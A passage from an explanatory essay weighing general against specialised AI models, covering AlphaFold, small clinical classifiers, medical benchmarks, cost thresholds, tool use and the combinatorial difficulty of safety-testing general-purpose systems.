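Protein structure is another. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence. Its network is designed to output positions in space instead of words. Goldfeder and colleagues use it as their main example, and they expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do neither as well as a specialist, unless it had specialised parts. They also argue that as computing power grows, developers need to build in less knowledge about proteins,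 but a system can still benefit from training only on proteins. The low scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on biological sequences fit this view, although those tests did not involve predicting structures.

A model built for one routine task can be very small. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights that sorts patients' online messages by what they need, such as a repeat prescription. It beat a general model with 7 billion weights and a medical model. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because only the small model had been trained on that hospital's messages. A fine-tuned large model might have matched it, but would have cost far more to run for a task that only requires picking the right category.

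Specialized models can also be better in part of a field. In *MEDSYN* (2026), medical models scored 64.1% on difficult heart and lung cases, against 60.0% for the leading commercial models and 46.2% for general models with published weights that were about ten times the size of the medical models. Across all eight specialties, however, the commercial models were the most consistent.

### Between one model and many

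Many of the systems in these comparisons fall between a plain general model and a specialized model built from scratch. Gemini's Olympiad version had extra mathematical training, and AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's training method. This extra work raises a, the cost of adapting the general model to each task in the cost formula. If a is $3 million instead of $0.5 million, the threshold rises from 53 tasks to 72, which is still far fewer than the number of possible uses most large companies list.

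A general model can also call specialist programs as tools. It can run Stockfish to choose a chess move or AlphaFold to predict a protein structure, and then explain the answer. This combines the specialist's accuracy with the general model's ability to interpret a request. The general model still has to identify when it needs the tool and detect output that makes no sense.

Whether such a combination counts as one system depends on what someone wants to know. For a customer who types a question and gets a good answer, it is one system, just as ChatGPT is one product made of several models. To find out how much the general model itself contributes, someone could give the combination a task for which it has no tool. A "big switch" would fail completely, while GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote its own tools for unfamiliar games.

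The boundary between general and specialised models is also blurred inside networks. Many large language models send each piece of text through only some of their weights, which a small routing part of the network selects. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as specialisation inside an apparently general model. The robot researchers suggest a similar design, in which tasks share the parts that process images and predict what will happen next, while small specialised parts control the movements. All the parts would be trained together and stored in one file, so most people would call it one model, even if two tasks used largely different weights.

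### Testing a system that can do anything

Breadth also makes a system harder to test for safety. A team testing chess software knows what the software is for and what a correct answer looks like, and can sample thousands of positions. A general model's uses aren't limited in this way. Even if it had only 20 skills and people never combined more than three, testers would have to try 20 single skills, 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three, each with countless possible requests.

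Goldfeder and colleagues call testing skills one by one "a Sisyphean endeavor" because there is effectively no limit to the number of possible skills. They are writing about measuring intelligence, but the same difficulty applies to safety. The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, argued that people use general-purpose systems in so many ways that it is hard for developers to foresee the uses, identify the risks and test how a system will behave in each situation.

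Narrow systems have the problem too, as AlphaZero's losses at brick tic-tac-toe show, but the damage is usually limited to one task, such as a lost game of chess. A general model that has passed every test as a customer-service assistant still has whatever it learned about chemistry or computer security in its weights, and a user may find a way to extract it. A company can restrict what the assistant is allowed to do, but then it has to test the restrictions too.
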